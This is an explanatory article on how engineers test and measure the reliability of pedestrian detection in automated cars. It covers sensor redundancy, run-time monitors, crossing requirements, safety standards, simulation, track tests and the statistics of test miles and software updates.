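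- **Training data.** If developers train the camera and lidar networks on recordings from the same drives, people who are rare in one set are rare in the other. Both networks may then be weak at recognising a wheelchair user or a small child.
- **Fusion logic.** Separate sensors can't correct a mistake in the software that combines their reports. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but they all fed the same flawed prediction software.

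Timing faults can also make a vote between channels fail, even when each channel works well on its own. The fault simulator that Possenti and colleagues built includes camera frames that arrive 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late. At 50 km/h, a car covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so software that treats the late frame as current places a stationary pedestrian 11 metres too far away. A voting program might then count the camera and lidar reports as two different people with one vote each, and brake for neither.

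Weast is therefore right that a car doesn't miss 1 per cent of pedestrians just because one of its detectors does. But nobody can assume that adding a second detector with the same miss rate reduces the figure to 0.01 per cent. To measure the combined miss rate, testers have to run both detectors through the same encounters and count the pedestrians that both miss.

Redundancy is attractive because it reduces the testing needed, but much of that benefit is lost when the correlation between the channels' failures must also be shown to be low. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For two channels that each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, the correlation would have to be around 0.01 or lower. Showing that requires roughly 30,000 independent encounters, about as many as showing directly that both channels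 miss the same pedestrian in no more than one encounter in 10,000.

### Monitors that flag likely misses

A *run-time monitor* is software that checks a detector while the car is driving and warns when the detector is probably making a mistake. A simple monitor compares channels. If the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, one of them must be wrong. In Cao and colleagues' test, a comparison would have flagged the 34.5 per cent of pedestrians that only one detector found, but not the 37.1 per cent that both missed.

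A monitor can also look for signs of trouble inside the detector. The detector's confidence scores are little help, because a person it has missed completely may have no box and therefore no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) instead uses the network's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes before it outputs its list of objects.

TRIM monitors a lidar detector called CenterPoint without changing it. At two early stages, the detector produces a total of 384 grids of activations per frame. TRIM reduces each grid to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small neural network takes these numbers from four frames, half a second apart, and estimates the probability that the detector is missing at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

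Yatbaz and colleagues tested this on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. The detector had missed at least one person or object in 918 of them, about 15 per cent. They report AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen frame with a miss as riskier than a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing would score 0.5. TRIM scored 0.704 with four frames and 0.686 with only one, so the earlier frames helped only slightly. A monitor based on the detector's confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more objects that the detector is confident about.

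False alarms are the main obstacle. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, TRIM also has to flag 75.9 per cent of the frames without one. In this test, that means about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 per cent. A car that braked at every warning would be braking most of the time. At a stricter setting that catches half of the misses, TRIM flags 23.9 per cent of the frames without a miss, and about 27 per cent of its warnings are correct.

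Yatbaz and colleagues don't offer TRIM as a safety mechanism on its own. They suggest combining it with other evidence, which would add little processing time, since TRIM's final step takes less than 0.2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They tested it with only one detector and one dataset. A warning doesn't identify which object the detector missed or where it is, so the planner could use the warning to slow the car down but not to avoid a particular person.

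## Requirements for the detector and the tests that check them

A miss rate that is acceptable in a slow shuttle can be dangerous in a car at 60 km/h. Engineers therefore start from what the vehicle has to do, derive the detector's requirements from that, and only then choose the tests.

### From a pedestrian crossing to a limit on missed frames

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues from Bosch and the University of York examine one case in detail. Their automated car drives in British towns, by day and in variable weather, at up to 60 km/h. The hazard is that the car fails to stop while somebody is using a pedestrian crossing, so they require the car as a whole to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

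They then turn this into requirements for the detector, a neural network that receives 30 images a second from a camera near the rear-view mirror. It must work throughout the operational design domain and also cope with specified faults, such as a scratched lens. The other requirements contain numbers:

| Requirement | Number | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the detector must find anyone on or close to the crossing | 50 m | Derived from speed and braking |
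| Meaning of "close to the crossing" | Within 1 m | Assumed |
| Largest error in a person's position | 50 cm | Judged to leave enough margin |
| Misses of the same person | No more than 1 in 5 frames | Judged from the frame rate and the software that follows |

Only the first number comes from a calculation, and it doesn't quite work. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second, which is 5.6 metres per second squared. They conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. But the braking formula gives half that:

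$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 5.6} \approx 25 \text{ metres}$$

The other 25 metres would cover 1.5 seconds of driving before the brakes come on, but they don't mention such a delay. A gentler deceleration of 2.8 metres per second squared would also give 50 metres. If the 50-metre figure is a mistake, it is a safe one, because it requires the detector to find people earlier than necessary.

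The limit on misses is based on the design of the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. The limit also allows for the car's limited computing power, which may prevent the detector from finding everyone in every frame. However, "no more than 1 in 5" could mean two things. Braking from 60 km/h at the paper's braking rate takes three seconds, or 90 frames. If the limit is an average, the detector may miss a person in 18 of those frames, and all 18 could be consecutive. They would last 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 10 metres. If the limit applies to every run of five frames, misses must be at least five frames apart. A detector that misses a person in 5 per cent of frames at random would then break the rule in about half of all three-second approaches, although its average miss rate is a quarter of the limit.

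A vote over several frames raises the same difficulty. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues consider a system that accepts a pedestrian found in at least two of three frames. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90.2 per cent of single frames, the vote raises this to 97.3 per cent, but only if the three frames are independent, which neighbouring frames seldom are. Engineers could derive a limit on missed frames, rather than set it by judgement, by working backwards from a collision, as Salay and colleagues did to get their figure of 14.

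A position error within the limit can still make the car misapply the one-metre rule. Suppose a woman stands 80 centimetres from the crossing and the detector places her 50 centimetres too far away, which the limit allows. The car then treats her as 1.3 metres away and assumes that she isn't going to cross. To include everyone within one metre, the software would have to react to anyone who appears to be within 1.5 metres. The requirement also doesn't specify how often the error may exceed 50 centimetres. If errors along one axis follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, about 4.6 per cent of them exceed the limit.

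The requirements also set no limit on how often the detector may fail altogether, which is needed to relate them to the human baseline of about one police-reported pedestrian crash every 12 million miles. Suppose a car meets somebody at a crossing once every two miles, and all pedestrian crashes happen at crossings. To match human drivers, the car could hit someone at most once in six million such encounters. Pedestrian crashes actually happen in many other places too, so the rate engineers could allow at crossings would be lower.

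Gauerhof and colleagues deliberately do not address unnecessary stops. A detector that reported a pedestrian at every crossing would meet their distance requirement, so a complete specification also has to limit false alarms.

### Safety cases and the standards behind them

Requirements like these form part of a safety case, which starts with a claim, for example that the car stops for anyone on a crossing. An argument breaks this claim into smaller ones about the camera, detector, planner and brakes, each supported by evidence such as test results. The safety case must also record the assumptions behind the claims.

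To keep the Bosch and York example simple, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that people cross the road only at the crossing. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar restriction, since it didn't give pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere else. A reviewer who checked only the test results, and not assumptions like these, could approve a dangerous car even if every result was satisfactory.

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard that deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. Si and colleagues argue that the standard doesn't suit neural networks, because engineers can't divide a network into small parts and check each part against its own specification. A network can also miss a pedestrian when the electronics and software have no faults.

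**ISO 21448** (2022) covers that second kind of failure. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers have to look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual coat, that lead to dangerous behaviour. They then test both for known hazards and for ones nobody has thought of yet. The 2022 edition extends to full automation. Si and colleagues object that the standard focuses on driver assistance, where a person can take over, but they are referring to the 2019 edition.

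**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, as in the crossing example. They also have to specify and check the training and test data, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and continue monitoring after release.

**UL 4600**, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that the safety case must cover and requires an independent assessment. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements used to check whether the safety argument still holds once the vehicle is in use. In the crossing example, one indicator could be how often people step into the road away from the crossing.

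None of the three sets a numerical pass mark, such as a maximum miss rate. ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to choose and justify a criterion, and mentions GAMAB and positive risk balance as possible grounds. This flexibility makes sense because no single miss rate would suit every vehicle, speed and street, but it lets two manufacturers follow the same standards and accept very different risks. An independent assessor helps only if willing to challenge the manufacturer's target as well as the evidence that the car meets it.

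### Recorded data

The cheapest test is to run the detector on recorded drives in which people have marked every pedestrian. This measures accuracy, and it can also measure consistency if the labels identify each person across frames.

Mistakes in the labels can hide the detector's misses. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a recording and the labellers overlook 20 of them, mostly small figures in the shade. If the detector misses the same 20 and 10 others, its measured miss rate is 10 out of 980, or about 1 per cent. The true rate is 3 per cent. Labels therefore need to be independent of the detector. If labellers start from boxes drawn by a similar network and correct them, they are likely to overlook the people that both networks miss. Testers can estimate how often this happens by having a second person label a sample from scratch or by comparing the labels with lidar data from the same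 drive.

Testers also need images from places that don't appear in the training data. If they split a video's frames at random into training and test images, a test image may show the same woman on the same corner as a training image taken a thirtieth of a second earlier. A network can then score well by memorizing the corner. To avoid this, testers keep whole streets, or preferably whole towns, out of the training data.

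Gauerhof and colleagues checked their own requirements using JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and found that it met few of them. It contains no British streets, fog, running pedestrians or people with disabilities. Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres, and most videos used come from one location. The camera's resolution and position were suitable, but none of the videos were recorded with camera faults such as scratched lenses. They couldn't check the limit on missed frames because they had no software to follow detections through a video.

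In their results, the detector missed more pedestrians at greater distances, where people appear smaller in the image. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, it missed 29 per cent of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. It missed 47 per cent of fully visible people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, and 8 per cent of those between 100 and 200 pixels. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels in the earlier example, an adult at 50 metres is 35 pixels tall, so the test may not have covered anyone at the distance where the requirement applies. Si and colleagues suggest scoring detectors separately for people 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres away, which would expose a gap like this.

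Snow is another example of how a test set can mislead. The detector missed slightly fewer pedestrians of most sizes in snowy scenes, but the snow was on the ground and not falling, so the result doesn't show that the detector works in a snowstorm. Other public data has similar gaps. In *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Three included rain, but none was known to include snow or fog, and none recorded whether the car's headlights were dipped or on full beam.

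Running the same recording again adds little evidence, since a finished network normally gives the same output for the same image. The strength of the test depends on how many different people and places the recordings show. A recording also can't show how the scene would change if the car drove differently. If the software would have braked two seconds earlier than the human driver did, the video after that point no longer matches what the car's camera would have recorded.

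### Simulation

In a simulator, the software can control the car, so its actions affect what happens next. Testers can also repeat a scene with more fog or a lower sun while keeping everything else the same.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, used the CARLA driving simulator in this way to test the detection of stop signs, not pedestrians. The simulated car approached a sign at a constant 30 mph while five object detectors processed images from its front camera. To pass, the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, and not fall below that afterwards. The researchers calculated a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, using a version of the earlier stopping formula in which braking depends on the road's friction. They chose the 0.75 threshold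 for this experiment and don't offer it as a general safety limit.

The first set of tests had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Fog and a low sun reduced the detectors' performance more than any other weather setting.

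In clear weather with an unobstructed view, the five detectors were confident well before the car reached the stopping distance. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, their average confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and didn't reach the threshold until the car was within 13.55 metres. On a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later, and passed 0.75 only about 12.5 metres from the sign. A planner that began braking when confidence first peaked might have released the brakes when it fell.

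Failures in rain would be worse than the test suggests, because Vassilev and colleagues applied the dry-road stopping distance to every scenario. Their formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt, so a detector that became confident 30 metres from the sign would pass the test in heavy rain even though the car would need about 20 metres more to stop.

They also drove a real car towards a stop sign that a standing person partly hid. A human driver stayed in control, and the researchers ran the detectors on the camera images. They report one approach at each of two speeds:

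| Speed | Stopping distance | What happened to average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | About 6 m | Above 0.75 from 28 m, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered at about 7 m |
| 25 mph | About 19 m | Almost zero until 19 m, then above 0.75 shortly before 13 m |

These two drives show that late detection and sudden losses of confidence also happen with a real camera, but they are too few to show whether CARLA gets the distances or frequencies right. CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera doesn't blur at speed. The researchers describe the real-car check as qualitative.

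In the 25 mph drive, all five detectors agreed that there was no sign. The researchers normally treat disagreement between the detectors as a warning, so this failure produced none. Similarly, comparing camera and lidar detections does not reveal a missed person when both sensors miss the same one.

The study measures accuracy and how consistent the detector's confidence is as the car approaches the stop sign, but it doesn't measure reliability. Almost every scenario uses a different combination of settings, so few combinations are repeated even though the total number of scenarios is large. The settings also occur at different frequencies in the simulator than on the road. Extending the method to pedestrians would be harder because, unlike stop signs, they walk, turn around and step out from behind vehicles.

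### Changes that shouldn't matter

*Metamorphic testing* can find errors even if nobody has labelled the pedestrians in the images. Testers change an image in a way that should either leave the detector's output the same or change it predictably, then compare the two outputs. If the image becomes slightly darker, the detector should still find the same people. If testers mirror the image, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions. Any other difference between the outputs is an error.

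Suppose 1,000 images contain one pedestrian each. The detector finds 900 of the pedestrians in the original images and 880 in darker copies:

| | Found in darker copy | Missed in darker copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in original** | 860 | 40 |
| **Missed in original** | 20 | 80 |

The overall miss rate rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, but the detector's answer changes for 60 people, so its output is three times as sensitive to light as the change in miss rate suggests. Metamorphic testing measures consistency, so the 80 people the detector misses both times don't count as errors.

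A computer can easily make thousands of altered copies of an image, but they all show the same person in the same street. Testers also have to be sure that the change shouldn't affect whether the detector finds the pedestrian. If they add so much fog that nobody could see the pedestrian, a miss isn't a fault in the detector. Programs that generate rain or darkness can also distort the person. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest using such a program to fill the gaps in their data, but someone would have to check that its images resemble what a real camera records.

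The same idea works with real objects. For example, the IIHS changed only the dummy's clothes and found that reflective strips made some cars fail to react.

### Track tests

In track tests, a real car with its own sensors, software and brakes approaches a pedestrian dummy. This tests the whole system, so engineers can see whether the car stops as well as whether it detects the dummy.

Under FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, the car has to avoid touching the dummy in each of these situations:

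| Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the near side | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day; dark with dipped beam; dark with full beam |
| Adult running across from the far side | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day; dark with dipped beam; dark with full beam |
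| Adult walking away along the car's path | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day; dark with dipped beam; dark with full beam |

Euro NCAP's revised procedures for 2026 use the same walking and running speeds, with cars braking from up to 60 km/h. Its night tests use street lighting when an adult crosses the road, and full-beam headlights on an unlit road when an adult walks along it. The US test with a crossing adult is harder in this respect because the only light comes from the car's headlights. Cicchino's crash data showed no benefit from emergency braking on unlit roads, so a crossing test without street lighting is a useful addition.

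A car can earn some of the points towards its Euro NCAP safety rating by slowing down before it hits the dummy, but under FMVSS 127 any contact is a failure.

As of early December 2026, the US standard is in force, but manufacturers don't yet have to comply. NHTSA's proposed two-year delay isn't final, so the deadline is still September 2029 for major manufacturers and September 2030 for small ones. Some headlines, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, present the extension as settled, although the FenderBender article describes a proposed rule. The proposal would also clarify how far the car's speed may vary in a test and add checks that the system can detect its own malfunctions.

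CollisionWeek reports that NHTSA bases the delay partly on early tests in which 2025 models had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Land Line quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars and therefore unable to sell them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reproduced in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The poor results in low light are a reason to doubt that manufacturers can meet the deadline, but also a reason to want the requirement soon.

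The industry's objections predate the proposal. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The head of the main US carmakers' association said the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers and do little for safety. The association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

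### What one passed run is worth

Hsu reports NHTSA-supervised track tests of eleven cars from the 2020 model year. The cars approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h, and testers recorded whether the collision warning came on. When the dummy crossed the car's path, the warning came on in 96 of 104 runs by day, 54 of 81 at night with dipped beam, and 79 of 96 at night with full beam.

With dipped beam, cars 2 and 11 each gave a warning in only three of six runs with a crossing dummy, which either walked from the near side or ran from the far side. Each car warned at least once in both situations, so its response must have varied between runs of the same test. A single run could therefore have made either car seem much more or less reliable than it was.

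The table compares four possible rules for passing a test, assuming that the runs are independent:

| Rule | Car that fails half its runs | Car that fails 20% | Car that fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one run | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Pass at least 5 of 7 | 23% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| Pass 7 of 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 93% |
| Pass 30 of 30 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 74% |

One run can't distinguish a good car from a bad one. Allowing two failures in seven runs makes a good car less likely to fail through bad luck, but it also passes most cars that fail one run in five. Requiring 30 successes in a row catches nearly all of those, but it rejects a quarter of the cars that fail only once in a hundred runs.

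FMVSS 127 sets no minimum number of runs in each situation. The table above contains eleven combinations of dummy and light. If testers run each combination once, a car that fails 20 per cent of the time in all eleven has about a 9 per cent chance of passing them all. But a car that fails half the time in just one combination, and never in the others, still passes half the time. Euro NCAP's procedures generally moved on to another speed after a run instead of repeating it, so they could also miss a failure confined to one situation.

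A count of successes can also hide late reactions. In the runs where car 11 gave a warning while driving with dipped beam, the warning came on average 0.18 seconds before impact for the walking dummy and 0.06 seconds for the running one, both of which were crossing. At 40 km/h, the car covers 2 metres in 0.18 seconds. By day, the warnings came 1.65 seconds before impact for the walking dummy and 1.29 seconds for the running one.

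Hsu used a statistical test to check whether each car treated crossing and non-crossing pedestrians alike. Cars 6 and 8 passed at night with dipped beam because each consistently failed to give a warning in all 11 of its runs. Car 2 gave a warning in three of six runs with a crossing dummy and five of six with a non-crossing one, and the test found no significant difference. With so few runs, that isn't evidence that the car treats the two alike.

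Track tests measure whether the whole system works in a few chosen situations, and repeated runs also show how consistent it is. With enough runs, testers could measure reliability in one of those situations, but not on the street, where people wear different clothes, walk in groups and change their minds. The manuals for Hsu's eleven cars list many conditions that the tests left out. According to some manuals, the system may not recognise people who carry luggage, use an umbrella or sit in a wheelchair.

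### Silent operation behind a human driver

Before engineers let the software drive in traffic, they can install it in a car that a person drives. The software receives live sensor data and decides when it would brake or steer, but its commands don't reach the controls. Engineers then compare its decisions with what the driver did.

Suppose drivers brake for a pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and the software would have braked at least as early in 9,700 of them, later in 280 and not at all in 20. Engineers would start with the last 20. Some may be harmless, for example if someone was waiting well back from the kerb and the driver stopped to let them cross. In others, the detector may have missed the person. Engineers would also examine cases in which the software would have braked and the driver didn't. These may be false alarms, or the driver may have overlooked somebody.

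Comparing the software with the driver doesn't reveal pedestrians whom both overlook, such as a man in dark clothes who stays at the kerb. Engineers can find some of these cases by looking at later frames. A detector that misses a woman at 60 metres may find her at 15, and a program can then trace her movement back through the recording to work out where she was earlier and how late the detector found her. This doesn't help with people whom the detector never finds.

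Silent operation comes closest of these tests to measuring reliability, because the car meets pedestrians as often, and in the same conditions, as it would in ordinary use. Engineers can't repeat an encounter to see whether the live system would respond the same way, but they can replay the recording through new software, as Uber did with the data from the Tempe crash.

However, the software's decisions don't control the car. If it would have braked gently two seconds before the driver did, nobody can observe whether the pedestrian would have walked on, waited or waved the car through. The driver also keeps the car out of situations that the software might have got into. If the driver slows down near a school, the detector has more time to react to a child who runs out, and the recording shows it reacting in time. The software might have approached at the speed limit, which would have left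 the detector much less time.

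## What test miles can prove, and how software updates change it

Once the software drives in traffic, engineers can count its crashes per mile and compare the rate with human drivers'. Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove anything about its death rate. Companies usually change the software long before it has driven that far.

### How far a fleet must drive without a death

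Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The simplest case is a fleet that has no deaths at all. If deaths occur at a rate of $F$ per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is

$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

Suppose the fleet is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The further it drives, the less likely it is to have a clean record. Once that probability has fallen to 5 per cent, a clean record is good evidence that the fleet's true rate is lower than the human one. Setting $e^{-Fn}$ equal to 0.05 gives

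$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F} \approx \frac{3.0}{F}$$

Kalra and Paddock use the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This result's 95 per cent confidence level means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering the distance without a death. It doesn't mean that the fleet is 95 per cent likely to be safer than human drivers. If ten companies each drove 275 million miles with fleets no safer than human drivers, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one company had no deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. That would cut the distance to 64 million miles, but a fleet no safer than human drivers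 would then have a 50 per cent chance of covering it without a death.

The same formula works for any event with a known human rate:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a pedestrian | About 0.27 | 1.1 billion |
| Death of anyone | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Police-reported pedestrian crash on a city street | 8.4 | 36 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
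| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

The figure of one pedestrian death every 370 million miles is approximate. It is based on Koopman and Widen's rate of one death every 74 million miles, with pedestrians making up about a fifth of deaths. The pedestrian crash rate comes from Teoh and colleagues, and the other three rates from Kalra and Paddock.

A hundred cars would need about 50 years to cover 1.1 billion miles. Waymo's fleet is much larger, and was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, when NHTSA opened the investigation described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in under three years and 1.1 billion in more than ten.

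A fleet needs fewer miles to show that it is safer than human drivers when those drivers are more dangerous. The distance required falls from 275 million miles to 222 million at Koopman and Widen's death rate for the United States, and rises to 575 million at their rate for the United Kingdom.

Human drivers would average three deaths over the distance in each case, because $F$ multiplied by $n$ is always 3. If a fleet turned out to be twice as dangerous as they are, it would average six deaths over the same distance. This kind of evidence therefore arrives only after deployment, and the people on the street take part in producing it. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone. They recommend other methods alongside it, such as simulation and pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. (Backup sensors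 don't remove the problem, since showing that they fail independently takes about as much data.)

### Why showing an improvement takes more miles

The fleet needs the fewest miles if no deaths occur. After one death, it needs 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two deaths it needs 578 million.

Proving that a fleet is better by some definite amount is much harder. Let $H$ be the human death rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula is

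$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5 per cent, and using 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80 per cent chance of passing. A fleet with a death rate 20 per cent below the human one would need to drive about 11 billion miles. Human drivers would average 124 deaths over that distance and the fleet 99. The fleet's count could easily be ten higher or lower by chance, so a difference of 25 is only just large enough to detect. Leaving out the 0.842 would cut the distance to 5 billion miles, but the safer fleet would then fail the test half the time.

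Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed to prove it, because the calculation squares the difference between the two rates. A 10 per cent improvement, the threshold for early deployment discussed earlier, would take about 51 billion miles to prove, or nearly 500 years at Waymo's October 2025 pace. For pedestrian deaths alone, proving even a 20 per cent improvement would take about 46 billion miles.

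A requirement to be "no worse" is easier to check if it allows some tolerance. Kalra and Paddock mention tests of *non-inferiority*, which check only whether the new system is worse by more than a set margin. Suppose a regulator accepts anything up to 10 per cent above the human death rate, and the fleet's true rate is 20 per cent below it. By the same formula, the fleet would need about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. That is still far too many to drive before release, and the regulator would have to explain to the public why a slightly more dangerous car could pass.

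Even these distances are too short, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Koopman and Widen's later figure is equivalent to 1.35. The baseline would change during a test that runs for decades.

### Injuries, near misses and hard braking

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so a fleet can prove a lower injury rate much sooner than a lower death rate. Proving a 20 per cent improvement takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes of all kinds. Waymo's fleet could have driven the first distance in about 19 months and the second in about 8.

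To draw a conclusion about deaths, though, one has to assume that deaths fall in step with injuries. The assumption fails if an automated car prevents mostly mild crashes and causes severe ones. In this invented example, human drivers and an automated fleet cover the same distance on the same roads:

| Roads | Injury crashes, human | Deaths, human | Injury crashes, automated | Deaths, automated |
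|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow city streets | 900 | 5 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Fast, unlit roads | 100 | 15 | 150 | 22.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 240 | 23 |

The automated fleet has 76 per cent fewer injury crashes than the comparison group but 15 per cent more deaths. On each kind of road, an injured pedestrian is equally likely to die in either group. The fleet has more deaths only because its remaining crashes happen where cars are moving fast. Most US pedestrian deaths happen on faster roads, so a good injury record on slow streets is weak evidence about deaths after a company expands to other roads. Adding up the estimated risk of death in each collision, based on its speed, would be better than counting every injury equally.

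Near misses and hard braking are even more common, so a large fleet could record many within weeks, but they are harder to interpret. A drop in hard braking may mean that the car is detecting pedestrians earlier and slowing gently, or that it is failing to detect them at all. The car's log shows smooth driving even when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, sees that the car isn't slowing and jumps back.

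A near miss usually means passing within a set distance of somebody, such as a metre, or coming within a set time of a collision. If the software calculates these measures from its own detections, it can't record a near miss with a person it never detected. To find those near misses, someone has to check a sample of the video independently or use cameras on the street.

Engineers can test the link between near misses and crashes among human drivers by checking whether those who brake hard more often also crash more often. But even a strong link may not hold for automated cars. People who brake hard are often following too closely or looking away, and an automated car has different reasons for braking late.

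### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Waymo claims 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. That difference is far larger than the differences in these calculations, so it takes fewer miles to detect. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was claiming "twelve times fewer" such crashes, which is also a reduction of about 92 per cent.

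Waymo's result depends heavily on its choice of benchmark. If its cars had even one pedestrian injury crash over that distance, a 92 per cent reduction implies that human drivers would have had at least 12 under the benchmark. That is at least one every 4.7 million miles, about two and a half times the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes that Teoh and colleagues found on city streets. A higher benchmark may be fair, since police reports miss some injuries and robotaxis may spend more time where many people are on foot. But the result then rests partly on adjustments Waymo made when assessing its own cars.

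Teoh and colleagues work for an insurers' institute, so their comparison is a useful check. But they kept only six pedestrian incidents, which is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 13. If they had expected 20 incidents from human drivers, for example, the reduction could have been between about 35 and 89 per cent.

56.7 million miles is too few to show much about deaths. Even a fleet six times as deadly to pedestrians as human drivers would have about a 40 per cent chance of killing none over that distance. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is fairly strong, but the claim that they kill fewer depends on the assumption about injuries and deaths.

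Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents two arguments that treat automated driving as a medical trial. A neurosurgeon says doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and he wants automated cars to spread quickly for the same reason. Someone who co-wrote a forthcoming book replies that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. That reply leaves out the control group, since doctors compare deaths in a trial with the number among patients who didn't get the drug. But the neurosurgeon's comparison doesn't account for software updates. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, and a company that changed the formula would have to test it again.

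### What an update does to the evidence

The statistics above assume that both the system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, describes this premise of the RAND argument in a mailing-list post that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. An update changes the system, and an expansion to new cities or faster roads changes how people use it, so the assumption no longer holds after either one.

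A software version may be driven for only a few weeks before it is replaced. Waymo issued one release on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November, eleven weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in between. That is enough to judge the rates of reported crashes and injuries, but not of police-reported pedestrian crashes, which takes 36 million miles even if none occur.

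Test miles driven before an update are still useful afterwards, because most of the car is unchanged and many updates correct a known fault. But engineers can't use those miles to estimate how likely an update is to introduce a new fault. For that they need the history of updates, to which the same formula applies. If a company has released 40 updates and none introduced a serious fault, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 7 per cent of its updates introduce one.

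Suppose a serious fault would make the car ten times as deadly. With a 7 per cent chance of one, the expected death rate after an update is

$$0.93 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 10 = 1.63$$

times the old rate. A car that had been 20 per cent safer than human drivers would then have an expected rate about 30 per cent above theirs. This is a pessimistic calculation, because it uses the upper limit for the risk and assumes that nobody notices the fault. It does show why testing each update, releasing it to a few cars at first and watching them closely can matter more than another 100 million miles on the old version.

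### Cases that only the new version fails

An update can reduce the total number of mistakes and still make new ones. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose engineers run both versions of a detector on the same 10,000 cases:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old version wrong** | 250 | 250 |

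The update reduces errors from 500 to 400, an improvement of 20 per cent. It fixes 250 of the old errors but adds 150 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 1.5 per cent of all cases. Someone who compared only the two totals would see the drop of 100 but miss the new errors.

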